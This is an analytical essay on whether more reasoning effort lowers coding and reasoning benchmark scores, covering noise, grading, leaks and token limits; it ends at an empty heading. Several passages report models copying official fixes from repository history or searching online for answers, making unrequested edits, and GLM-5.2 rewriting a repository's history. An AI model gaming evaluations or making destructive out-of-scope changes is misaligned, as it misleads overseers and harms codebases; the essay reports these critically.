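The totals of 90 and 85 are pass@4 counts, so they don't show whether Claude Sonnet 5's pass rate fell. A task counts as lost if it goes from one pass in four to none, a change of only one run. The count doesn't change at all when a task goes from one pass to four, which adds three successful runs. If every lost task had passed once at high and every gained task once at xhigh, the 19 tasks together would lower the pass rate by five runs out of 452, or 1.1 percentage points. Improvements on the other tasks could easily offset that.

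DeepSWE's leaderboard ranks models by mean pass rate. *Should coding-agent benchmarks report task shape, not only aggregate Pass@1?*, a forum post by the maintainer of a coding tool, gives one model's leaderboard scores as 69.4% at high effort and 72.7% at max. The post doesn't name the model, but its file names refer to GPT-5.6. Of the three GPT-5.6 models that Sun and colleagues studied, only GPT-5.6-sol fits the post's cost of $3.47 per task at high effort.

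The post gives no error for the gain of 3.3 points, but we can estimate one. The chance of at least one pass in two tries is p + (1 − p)p, so the difference between pass@2 and the pass rate is the mean of p(1 − p). That is the quantity we need for the run part of the standard error. GPT-5.6-sol's pass@2 at xhigh is 79.9%. If its pass rate there lies between its scores at high and max, at about 71%, the mean of p(1 − p) is about 0.09. The standard error of a difference between two settings is then

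√(2 × 0.09 / (113 × 4)) = 0.020,

or 2.0 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 7.2, and it applies only to these 113 tasks. An interval for coding tasks in general would be wider. Even 904 runs are not enough to establish whether max is better than high for this model.

The same post divides the tasks by type. On 95 tasks that add features, the pass rate rose by 4.4 points, but on seven bounded fixes it fell from 64.3% to 57.1%, a difference of two runs out of 28. The author acknowledges that seven tasks are far too few to show that max is harmful for fixes, but still suggests using high for them for now. That advice is reasonable because max costs about 2.5 times as much on those tasks, though the drop in pass rate adds almost no support for it.

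*SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark on finding software vulnerabilities, draws a stronger conclusion from a drop of the same size. It reports 60 trials of GLM-5.1 at each setting. Without feedback during the task, the model passed four trials at low effort, two at medium and 11 at high. With feedback, it passed 15, 17 and 23. *SWE-Test* concludes that performance does not rise monotonically with effort across the two modes. But if the trials are independent, two identical settings with as few passes as low and medium effort had without feedback would differ by two or more passes about two-thirds of the time. High effort had the best score in both modes.

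### Would a second try at high effort have worked?

Sun and colleagues' laddering policy tries the lowest setting first and retries at the highest if that fails, so it can't do worse than the highest setting alone. An appendix adds a fairer comparison, with two tries at the same setting. The researchers calculated how often at least one run passed across all pairs of different runs of a task.

| Model | Lower and higher setting | Two tries at lower | One try at each | Two tries at higher |
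|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | low, xhigh | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | low, xhigh | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | low, xhigh | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low, xhigh | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | high, max | 52.7% | 57.5% | 61.5% |

For all five models, two tries at the higher setting beat one try at each.

In a comparison of single runs, a task is lost if the lower-effort run passes and the higher-effort run fails. The expected share of lost tasks is the success rate with one try at each setting, minus the pass rate at the higher setting. If a second higher-effort run replaces the lower-effort run, the expected share of tasks where the replacement passes and the other run fails is the success rate with two tries at the higher setting, minus the same pass rate. This second share is larger for every model, so two runs at the higher setting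 would show more "lost" tasks than a comparison between lower and higher effort. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference is 5.2 points, or about six tasks.

If GPT-5.6-sol passes about 71% of its runs at xhigh, a second try at xhigh would succeed after 31% of the failures, and a try at low effort would succeed after 20%. Low effort would be the better second attempt if most lost tasks were suited to it, so most of them are more likely to be tasks that the model can solve at xhigh but happened to fail.

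Low effort could still be better on some tasks. With p as the pass probability at lower effort and q at higher effort, the advantage of two higher-effort tries over one of each is

mean of (1 − q)(q − p).

This is an average, so large benefits on some tasks can hide harm on others. Suppose higher effort raises the pass probability from 20% to 60% on 30% of tasks, lowers it from 80% to 20% on 5%, and changes nothing on the rest. The average chance that at least one of two tries passes would still be 2.4 points higher with both tries at higher effort than with one at each level, although low effort would be much better for about six of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

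We can also use the table to calculate how much the pass probabilities differ between settings. Twice the success rate with one try at each setting, minus the two same-setting success rates, equals the mean of (p − q)². For GLM-5.2 this is 2 × 57.5% − 52.7% − 61.5% = 0.8%, or 0.008. The square root is 0.09, so the typical difference between high and max on a task is about nine points. The estimate is rough because there are only 113 tasks, and the typical difference could be as large as about 18 points. Even so, max is unlikely to be much worse on a large group of tasks. For Claude Sonnet 5, the typical difference between low and xhigh is 32 points. Much of that must come from tasks on which xhigh is better, but the calculation can't separate them from tasks on which it is worse.

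The retry figures were published without margins of error, and each gap between the last two columns of the table could plausibly be off by a point or two. For four of the five models, the figures compare low with xhigh. They do not cover the step from high to xhigh, where Claude Sonnet 5's total fell, or the step from xhigh to max.

DeepSWE publishes the result of every run, so a sharper test would need no new ones. An analyst could use two of the four runs at each setting to find tasks where lower effort seems better, then check those tasks on the other two runs. If the apparent advantage was luck, it should disappear in the second pair.

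Two tries at the higher setting also cost more. For Claude Sonnet 5, they averaged $17.61 per task, compared with $10.99 for a low-effort try followed by xhigh if needed. Starting low may therefore be a sensible way to save money even if low effort isn't better at any particular task.

### ReasonBENCH and the effect of repetition

DeepSWE has only four runs per task, while *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran most of its configurations 30 times. It tested 12 models, and also tested ten prompting strategies on GPT-4.1 nano alone. Its six benchmarks cover arithmetic puzzles, college science, programming, questions that combine facts from several documents, sonnet writing and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Each test set has 50 to 109 items.

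On the questions that combine several documents, the best strategy beat its closest rival in 77% of paired runs. A comparison based on one run of each would fail to identify the better strategy almost a quarter of the time. If the scores are approximately normally distributed, averaging four runs of each would raise the 77% to about 93%, and averaging ten would raise it to about 99%.

Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variance of item scores by source. Differences between whole runs, where some runs scored higher on items in general, accounted for only 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. This supports an assumption behind McNemar's test and the formula for lost tasks, that luck affects each task separately. About a quarter of the variance remained after accounting for every factor in their analysis. The paper treats this as unexplained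 instability, but some of it is ordinary chance. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of solving an item, it will solve that item in some runs and fail it in others even when nothing else changes.

### Temperature 0

To test whether token sampling causes the variation, Potatmitis and colleagues ran three prompting strategies on three of the benchmarks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Two of the nine combinations of strategy and benchmark were uninformative because the score was always 0% or always 100%.

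ReasonBENCH concludes that token sampling can't be the main explanation for the variation. The experiment shows that scores can vary without token sampling, but it doesn't show that sampling contributes nothing when it is switched on. Tiny numerical differences on the server can make two runs diverge even at temperature 0, as Bjarnason and colleagues found with coding agents. Once the runs diverge, the spread of scores depends on how uncertain the model is about each item, whatever caused the first difference. Some of the three strategies may also make random choices of their own, which a model's temperature setting doesn't control. One of them, Fleet of Agents, uses a genetic-type search algorithm.

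### ReasonBENCH's effort sweep

Potamitis and colleagues then varied reasoning effort for GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, running the full suite ten times at each setting. (The paper lists three settings in one place and four, including "minimal", in another.) Output tokens rose steadily with effort, but differences in score stayed within the variation between runs. They conclude that extra reasoning "buys neither higher quality nor lower variance".

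This evidence is weaker for single items. The researchers classified each item as better, worse or unchanged according to whether the confidence intervals at two settings overlapped. With ten runs per setting, this test can detect only very large changes. If the intervals were Wilson intervals, they would separate only when the two settings differed by at least six passes out of ten. The test would then detect a real fall in pass probability from 70% to 40% about 5% of the time, and even a fall from 80% to 20% only 43% of the time. A finding of no significant change on an item is therefore nearly uninformative. The paper charts the results by item and by benchmark but does not list the scores, which makes it hard to apply a better test.

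For a whole benchmark, ten runs are more useful. The researchers assumed a standard deviation of four points between runs when they planned the study. With that much noise, ten runs at each of two settings have about a 75% chance of detecting a five-point difference on one benchmark, but less than a 20% chance of detecting a two-point difference. The average over six benchmarks varies less, so a general gain of five points would very likely have been detected. The sweep is reasonable evidence against a large benefit for these three models on these problems, but it can't exclude small gains or losses.

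It doesn't follow that effort rarely helps other models or other kinds of work. All three models are small and cheap, and they answered the questions directly instead of working as agents. Sun and colleagues, who also repeated their runs on questions with single answers, found large gains:

| Model and benchmark | Low effort (95% interval) | Highest tested effort (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, AIME 2026 | 75.7% (65–85) | 96.7% (93–99) |
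| Kimi K3, AIME 2026 | 65.7% (54–76) | 90.7% (85–95) |
| GPT-5.6-luna, GPQA Diamond | 81.8% (77–86) | 90.0% (86–94) |
| Kimi K3, GPQA Diamond | 84.2% (80–88) | 94.3% (91–97) |

GPT-5.6-luna is the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models in that study, so a small model can still gain from more effort. Its gain on DeepSWE is even larger. A model's success rate with two tries is at least its pass rate and at most twice its pass rate. The retry figures therefore put GPT-5.6-luna's pass rate at no more than 2.8% at low effort and at least 35.3% at xhigh.

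## Claude Opus 5 on FrontierCode: extra work that the grader penalises

Repeated runs can establish that a score fell, but they can't show that the model reasoned worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's score on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, declines above high effort. Each task was run five times at every effort setting. Anthropic attributes the decline to the model making more changes than the task requires at those settings, which the grader penalises.

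### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, not only whether the code works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks built with the maintainers of 36 open-source repositories, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. Cognition calls the full set Extended and the 100 hardest tasks Main.

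Every task has a list of criteria. Tests check that the new code works and breaks nothing else, and a language model judges style. The maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop a real change from being merged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution receives a weighted share of the criteria it meets.

FrontierCode grades scope, among other things. A scope criterion can list the files the agent may change, limit the number of changed lines or files, or use a language model to check whether the change stays within a particular function. Maintainers can make such a criterion a blocker.

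Working code can therefore score zero. In one task, the agent must send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output was the same, but the solution failed a blocker that requires the whole message to go through the function.

A few such failures are enough to lower the average. Suppose that 25 of the 500 attempts on Main produce working programs but score zero instead of 80% because unrequested edits break a scope blocker. The benchmark score then falls by 4 points.

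### Opus 5's scores and their likely error

Opus 5 did best at medium effort, with 53.4% on Main and 63.6% on Extended. Anthropic gives the model's scores at the other four effort settings only as points on charts. Main makes up two-thirds of Extended, so the two peaks at medium are not independent results.

We can still estimate how large a drop would need to be. A score between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), which is 0.249 for a mean of 53.4%. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.6, as assumed earlier for the Rails test, 40% of that variance is run noise. The standard error of the difference between two settings on Main is then

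√(2 × 0.4 × 0.249 / 500) = 0.020,

or 2.0 points. It would be 2.6 points with a correlation of 0.3. On Extended, with 150 tasks, it is about 1.6 points.

These figures apply only to FrontierCode's own tasks. If the effect of effort varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points, generalising to similar tasks raises the standard error on Main to 2.5 points. To be significant, a drop between two settings chosen in advance would have to exceed about 4 points for the benchmark's own tasks and about 5 points for similar tasks in general.

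Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, also peaks at medium effort. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, which compiles Cognition's results, lists it in first place with 54.6% at that setting. This is only modest support for a real effect, because medium would still come first one time in five if all five settings were equally good. Not all models share the pattern, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best at xhigh and GPT-6 Astra at max.

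### Evidence that extra edits cause the drop

Anthropic tested its explanation by adding a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task. It reports that this "recovered performance on most of these tasks" and concludes that the decline is not primarily a limitation of the model. The official scores come from runs without the instruction.

This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but Anthropic gives no numbers, and the experiment as described lacks a control that reruns the same tasks without the instruction. Some tasks scored badly at high effort by chance and would recover in a second set of runs with the original prompt, just as Opus 5's differences between low and xhigh disappeared in Weinberger and Hozez's repeat runs. Anthropic would also need to test the instruction at medium effort, where it might raise the score too.

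The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* describes an example from Cheng-Yuan Lee, a FrontierCode developer. At low effort, Opus 5 solved a task by changing one character. At xhigh, it solved the same task and also refactored 34 lines of the surrounding code. A single example doesn't show how often this happens.

Extra work can also make a model fail a check on other benchmarks. Sun and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task that GLM-5.2 passed at the lower of two effort settings. At max effort, it checked its work more but also rewrote the repository's history, which removed a commit the grader required it to preserve.

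Sometimes a score falls because of a fault in the grading. In earlier tests on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, Anthropic asked models to put tags around the finished report. At high effort, models occasionally left out the tags, and the grader scored complete reports as empty. Anthropic now has the model write its report to a file, and its control runs showed that this recovers the lost points. There is more reason to penalise an unrequested refactoring, because somebody has to review it, whereas a missing tag doesn't affect the quality of a report.

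Anthropic's advice to developers is consistent with its explanation. Its *Migration guide* for Opus 5 recommends stating the scope of narrow tasks explicitly. It also recommends removing old instructions to double-check work, because the model already does this unprompted and the instructions make it check too much. The guide describes max effort as useful for the most demanding tasks but "prone to overthinking on simpler ones", and advises developers to retest all the settings on their own work.

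Unrequested edits are a likely cause of the decline, though the published evidence doesn't show how much of it they explain. If they are the cause, the decline still matters to a team that wants to merge changes without editing them, since this is what FrontierCode measures, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 is worse at finding a solution. Cognition's records could show whether the extra edits caused the decline. If they did, the share of attempts that fail a behavioural test should stay level at effort settings above high, while the share that fail only on scope rises.

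### A dispute about the wrong benchmark

A widely shared Reddit post claimed that Opus 5's coding scores fall above high effort and that Anthropic's migration guide confirms it. Latitude, a vendor of software for AI agents, published a reply listing the post's four pieces of evidence. Two, a hallucination rate and a result on the benchmark AutomationBench, compare Opus 5 with other models, so they can't show the effect of effort. In the third, a test of code review, Opus 5 at xhigh was more precise but found fewer of the known issues. The fourth was the decline on FrontierCode.

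The post was right about FrontierCode but wrong about Anthropic's guide. The guide warns about max effort on simple tasks, but it doesn't say that coding scores fall above high effort. It recommends xhigh for long coding work that needs more depth than the default.

Latitude dismissed the FrontierCode decline as noise, but the figures it cited come from a different benchmark, Frontier-Bench v0.1, a set of 74 harder tasks from the team that made Terminal-Bench. Latitude described a gap of 1.1 points, from 44.4% at xhigh to 43.3% at max, "on a single run of one suite". Anthropic actually made five attempts at each task, or 370 per setting.

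The figures may not come from the same evaluation. Anthropic measured 44.4% at xhigh and 43% at max in its tests. The 43.3% figure matches a summary table whose Frontier-Bench results come from a separate evaluation by Harbor. The two evaluations can differ by more than the gap in question. For example, Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% in Anthropic's tests and 21.1% in Harbor's.

Latitude's conclusion is still correct for Frontier-Bench. Assuming the same correlation of 0.6, the standard error of a difference between two settings is about 2.3 points. The 1.4-point drop in Anthropic's own tests is well within that, and Anthropic describes it as within noise. Opus 5's score rose from 25% at low effort to 39% at high before levelling off.

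The drop amounts to about five attempts out of 370, few enough that something other than reasoning could have caused it. Anthropic's safety filters refused some requests in 4% of the attempts, or about 15, and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. If longer runs at max effort triggered the filters more often, the score would fall slightly for that reason alone. Anthropic doesn't report refusal rates by effort setting.

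The Decoder made the reverse mistake when it used Lee's account of FrontierCode's scope rules to explain small drops at max effort on Frontier-Bench and the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. Anthropic's description of Frontier-Bench mentions no such rules, and a drop within noise doesn't need a special explanation.

The programmer Moraru, in *Opus 5 xhigh vs max effort*, made a better case for a real effect. Moraru measured the points on three charts from Anthropic's launch announcement:

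| Benchmark | high | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | 39.4 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 65.2 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| CursorBench | 66.7 | 69.3 | 70.0 |

On the same charts, Opus 4.8 gained two to three points from xhigh to max on all three benchmarks. Moraru took this contrast as a sign that Opus 5's drops are real, but a difference between two changes is noisier than either change. On Frontier-Bench, Opus 5 lost about one point and Opus 4.8 gained 3.2, a difference of about four points with a standard error of around three. Moraru's more cautious conclusion, that max costs 12% to 15% more than xhigh on these benchmarks for no reliable gain, is better supported.

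### Latitude's own test

Latitude also ran Opus 5 on its own coding tasks, with 155 runs in two parts. It published its predictions beforehand, expecting scores to peak at a middle effort setting and then fall.

In the first part, the agent could run the project's tests while it worked. It attempted six bug-fixing tasks three times at each of the five settings and succeeded every time. The tasks were too easy to reveal a difference between settings, though Latitude concluded that effort "did nothing" when tests were available. The agent already passed everything at low effort, so it had no room to improve, and a small loss at max could easily go unnoticed in 18 runs.

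In the second part, Latitude hid the tests and had the agent attempt a single bug 13 times at each setting:

| Setting | low | medium | high | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (of 13) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The difference between low and max is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017), but the difference between xhigh and max could be (p = 0.11). More effort therefore helped Opus 5 with this bug, but the result doesn't show that effort helps with hidden tests in general, because all 65 runs used the same task. Latitude acknowledges this and says it chose the bug because it was the only task in its collection on which models had ever differed.

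According to Latitude, in the failed runs the model diagnosed the bug correctly, then rewrote a second file and changed a return value that the hidden tests checked. In the successful runs at max effort, it made a small change in the right file and left the other one alone. Unrequested edits were therefore the main cause of failure, as in Anthropic's account of FrontierCode, but higher effort made them less common.

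The prompts may explain this difference. Latitude told the agent to change as little as possible and warned that unrelated edits could fail the hidden tests. FrontierCode's standard prompt left Opus 5 enough freedom that Anthropic's extra instruction changed its results. Latitude suggests that higher effort makes the model follow instructions more closely, so it helps when the prompt limits the scope and hurts when it doesn't. That would fit both results, but nobody has reported testing it by running the same tasks at medium and max effort, with and without the instruction.

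Latitude sells tools to people who build agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject and in its main advice, which is to give agents a way to check their work. But it published its tasks and raw results, so others can check its findings, and it also published a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

### Choosing the best of five settings

For each model on the FrontierCode leaderboard, Lu and colleagues average five runs at every effort setting and report the highest average. There are two ways this can mislead someone comparing settings.

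Suppose all five effort settings are equally good and their errors are independent. Each has a 20% chance of coming first, so max would fail to come first 80% of the time even though effort makes no difference. The five settings can finish in 120 equally likely orders, and only one of them rises at every step, so more than 99% of charts would contain at least one drop. If the three highest effort settings are equally good and the other two are clearly worse, max still fails to come first two-thirds of the time.

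The winning score also tends to be too high, because the highest-scoring of several equally good settings has usually had good luck. With normally distributed errors, its expected score exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard errors for two settings, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five.

The standard error in this calculation covers only run noise, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers the scores at all five settings together. Under the earlier assumptions, it is about 1.4 points for one setting of Opus 5 on Main. If all five settings were equally good, reporting the best score would then inflate the result by about 1.6 points. The best-scoring setting would also appear about 2 points better than the average of the others and 3.3 points better than the worst.

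The 4-point threshold calculated earlier is therefore too low for comparing the best and worst points on a chart. The studentized range, a standard distribution for the gap between the highest and lowest of several averages, gives a threshold of about 5.4 points for five settings. The 44.4% on Frontier-Bench is also Opus 5's best result, so the small drop from there to max effort is even less surprising.

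Selecting each model's best setting can also distort comparisons between models, because a model with five settings has more chances of a lucky score than a model with one. The advantage is smaller when one setting is clearly better than the rest, because luck then rarely decides which setting scores highest. Anthropic's FrontierCode comparison is fairly safe from this distortion, since all four models in it have five settings. Opus 5's 6.9-point lead over Opus 4.8 on Main is much larger than any likely inflation, but the 0.1-point gap between Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 is too small to show which model is better.

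An evaluator can avoid the inflation by using some runs to choose the setting and the rest to calculate its published score, for example two and three of five runs. Publishing numerical scores for all five settings would be even more useful to anyone interested in the effect of effort.

### The opposite distortion: a leak on SWE-Bench Pro

Grading can also make higher effort look better than it is. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, agents could copy official fixes from the repository history. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on seven of 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and on 33 (75.0%) at xhigh.

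An agent that reads the official fix doesn't always need it. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-sol solved one task from the Open Library project in 15 model calls, for $0.19. At xhigh, it did the same work, then found the official fix in the history, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched exactly. Both runs passed, but the second took 27 calls and cost about five times as much.

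The corrected version removes the history and limits network access to approved package registries. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked these attempts. The table shows how many tasks each model solved at its lowest and highest tested reasoning settings, excluding runs without reasoning.

| Model | Settings | Original (of 44) | Corrected (of 44) |
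|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | low, xhigh | 17 → 37 | 21 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | low, xhigh | 25 → 32 | 22 → 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | low, xhigh | 27 → 34 | 26 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low, xhigh | 24 → 35 | 25 → 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | high, max | 29 → 31 | 24 → 19 |
| Inkling | low, max | 8 → 29 | 11 → 24 |
| Kimi K3 | low, max | 29 → 41 | 24 → 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | low, max | 26 → 37 | 24 → 32 |

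The correction lowered the models' scores by an average of one task at the lower effort setting and almost nine at the higher one. This cut the apparent average gain from more effort by about two-thirds, from 11.4 tasks to 3.6. The gain shrank for all eight models (sign test, p = 0.008), although their results aren't fully independent because they share the same 44 tasks.

Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 54.5% at low to 79.5% at xhigh in the original version, but fell from 56.8% to 50.0% in the corrected version. The difference between versions at xhigh is well established, since the model solved 13 tasks in the original version that it failed in the corrected one, and there were no tasks where the reverse happened (p = 0.0002).

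The fall from 56.8% to 50.0% is much weaker evidence because it is a net loss of three tasks, with one run per setting. Even if Claude Sonnet 5 lost three tasks and gained none, the p-value would be 0.25. The corrected results give no sign that xhigh helped this model, but they don't show that it hurt. Sun and colleagues also counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure, which may have penalised agents that had to work longer without the official fix.

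According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the version of FrontierCode used for Opus 5 gives zero to any run that its checks flag for consulting a source containing the solution. If Opus 5, like GPT-5.6-sol, looks for existing solutions more often at higher effort, this rule could explain part of its decline, and an instruction about scope might not remove that part. Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention flagged runs. Cognition could test this by publishing how many runs it set to zero at each effort setting.

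## Time, token and cost limits that cut long reasoning short

Many harnesses stop a run after a fixed time, number of tokens or amount of money, and count it as a failure if it hasn't finished. Runs at higher effort are longer, so more of them reach the limit. This can lower the pass rate even if the model reasons just as well as before. The drop can be highly statistically significant and can recur every time an evaluator repeats the test.

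### Two rates behind one score

When unfinished runs count as failures,

pass rate = share of runs that finish × pass rate among finished runs.

A hypothetical benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Given enough time, a model solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones at both low and high effort. Every run finishes at low effort, but at high effort the harness stops 30 of the 40 hard runs and only the easy runs all finish.

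| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share finished | 100% | 70% |
| Pass rate among finished runs | 66% | 81% |
| Pass rate over all runs | 66% | 57% |

The overall pass rate falls by 9 points and the pass rate among finished runs rises by 15, although effort doesn't change what this model can solve. Repeating the test a thousand times would only give the same figures more precisely.

Without the limit, the pass rate at high effort would be between 57%, if all 30 stopped runs still failed, and 87%, if they all passed. Low effort's 66% is inside that range, so the scores can't show which setting is better when every run can finish.

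### Why finished runs are a biased sample

The finished-only rate is too high in this example because the harness mostly stops runs on hard tasks. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans with an extreme personality trait, and varied DeepSeek-Reasoner's effort by giving it a budget of 2,000, 8,000 or 16,000 thinking tokens. At 2,000 tokens, the model usually used the whole budget on reasoning and returned nothing, and 88.8% of its responses were invalid. Its median error on the 45 or so questions it answered was 5.9%, compared with 25.7% and 24.2% at the larger budgets.

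Hobor and colleagues attribute the difference in errors to the answered questions being easier, although the errors alone would suggest that more reasoning had made the model four times less accurate. Comparing all three budgets on the same 45 questions would be fairer but would leave out the other 355. The limit affected the lowest setting most here, so an evaluator needs to count unfinished runs at every setting, not only the highest.

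An October 2026 study of logic problems gives both rates. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person stood in front of another. The problems had between 4 and 1,024 people, and each came in an original and a reworded version. Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking on and a budget of 24,000 tokens, had these results:

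| Version | Correct, all prompts | Correct, finished answers | Implied share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Reworded | 79.1% | 99.6% | 79.4% |

Almost all of the model's failures were therefore unfinished answers, not wrong ones. Jiang and Zhai conclude that evaluators must report both rates. Neither rate shows what the model would score with a larger budget, which for the original version could be anything from 87% to 100%. Counting unfinished answers as wrong is also harsh on yes-or-no questions, since random guesses on the unfinished prompts would have raised the score from 87.0% to about 93.5%.

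In the same study, GPT-5.4 could use up to 32,768 tokens, well above the average of about 2,000 it used on the original problems at high effort. The harness cut off none of its answers, and its accuracy on those problems rose with each increase in effort, from 77.1% without reasoning to 97.7% at low, 99.4% at medium and 99.9% at high.

On a separate set of 200 longer problems, with 2,048 people each, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the reworded versions fell from 67.5% without reasoning to 53.0% at low effort. Even if the two settings solved as few of the same problems as possible, the p-value would be about 0.03. That is only moderate evidence, since this is one of a dozen steps between settings in the study. No answer hit the limit here either, so if the drop is real, it must have another cause.

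### gpt-oss stopped at the same point

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose at high effort when their reasoning is stopped early. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Each model attempted every question three times at low, medium and high effort.

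They let each low-effort or medium-effort run finish and recorded the length of its reasoning. They then cut the high-effort reasoning on the same question at that length. For both runs, they took the option the model gave the highest probability at that point as its answer.

| Model and benchmark | Lower setting | Lower effort, finished | High effort, same point | Difference in points (95% interval) |
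|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20b, GPQA Diamond | low | 55.9% | 41.4% | 14.5 (7.7–21.2) |
| 20b, GPQA Diamond | medium | 64.9% | 47.5% | 17.4 (11.3–23.7) |
| 20b, MMLU-Pro | low | 64.2% | 43.3% | 20.9 (16.7–25.0) |
| 20b, MMLU-Pro | medium | 72.4% | 54.4% | 18.0 (14.5–21.5) |
| 120b, GPQA Diamond | low | 65.0% | 41.4% | 23.6 (16.3–30.6) |
| 120b, GPQA Diamond | medium | 68.5% | 44.9% | 23.6 (16.7–30.5) |
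| 120b, MMLU-Pro | low | 75.5% | 49.2% | 26.3 (21.9–30.5) |
| 120b, MMLU-Pro | medium | 79.1% | 54.9% | 24.2 (20.3–28.2) |

The intervals come from resampling questions. Resampling the three runs as well widens them somewhat, but none then includes zero.

This comparison favours lower effort by design, because the stopping point is the moment at which the lower-effort run had finished. Carlon and colleagues therefore also compared all runs at 512 tokens. Lower effort was ahead in all eight comparisons, by 2.8 to 19.0 points. They then split the pairs of runs by which had finished. The largest gap, between low and high effort for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, breaks down like this:

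| Finished within 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the low-effort run | 73.7% | 15.8 points |
| Neither run | 22.2% | 3.2 points |
| Both runs | 4.0% | 0.0 points |

In every comparison, at least 64% of the gap came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. When neither run had finished, the differences were small, went in both directions and were never significant. The study therefore provides little evidence that the first 512 tokens of high-effort reasoning are worse than those of lower-effort reasoning.

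When high-effort runs were interrupted, the model had usually not settled on an answer. On GPQA Diamond, both models scored 41.4% when their high-effort reasoning was cut off at the low-effort length, close to the 40.9% and 38.9% they scored with no reasoning in a separate check. Among runs with wrong answers, the correct option had a probability below 1 in 10,000 in nearly all finished lower-effort runs, but in at most a quarter of interrupted high-effort runs.

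High effort was sometimes the more accurate setting when it could finish, though Carlon and colleagues show this only on a chart. Their results on Omni-MATH-2, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, show accuracy at high effort recovering. The table gives the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b on 490 problems, from one run per setting, graded by GPT-5 mini.

| Stopped after | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
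| 512 tokens | 39.0% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| 1,024 tokens | 50.4% | 39.6% | 30.6% |
| 2,048 tokens | 59.0% | 53.9% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 tokens | 60.6% | 65.5% | 52.7% |

Low effort scores significantly higher than high effort at all four limits, so a benchmark with any of them would show a repeatable drop. A 2,048-token limit would rank the three settings from fastest to slowest. Doubling that limit to 4,096 tokens adds 1.6 points at low effort and 11.7 at high effort, and puts medium effort ahead of low.

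### Three ways to count an unfinished run

These experiments asked interrupted models for an answer, whereas most benchmarks give an unfinished run no credit. The choice between these two methods can matter more than the change being tested. Carlon and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, varying the prompt instead of the effort setting. One prompt told the model to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly. They ran it eight times on each of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions, alongside the ordinary prompt.

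| Limit | Prompt | Finished | Correct among finished | Correct if unfinished runs fail | Correct if unfinished runs must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | ordinary | 20.3% | 90% | 18.2% | 59.7% |
| 512 tokens | concise | 36.4% | 88% | 31.9% | 63.5% |
| 2,048 tokens | ordinary | 72.1% | 80% | 58.0% | 72.1% |
| 2,048 tokens | concise | 82.3% | 80% | 65.6% | 73.1% |

With a 512-token limit, the concise prompt scores 13.8 points higher than the ordinary prompt if unfinished runs count as failures, 3.8 points higher if they are forced to answer, and 2 points lower if they are excluded. All three figures come from the same runs. Raising the limit also lowers the ordinary prompt's pass rate among finished runs from 90% to 80%, because runs on harder questions begin to finish.

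The concise prompt's advantage came only partly from finishing sooner. Among pairs in which neither run had finished, it still scored 2.7 points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0), so it had also changed the early reasoning. But the advantage depended on the tight limit. In separate runs with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the concise prompt scored 2.7 points lower than the ordinary one (interval 1.3 to 4.1).

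### When memory runs out

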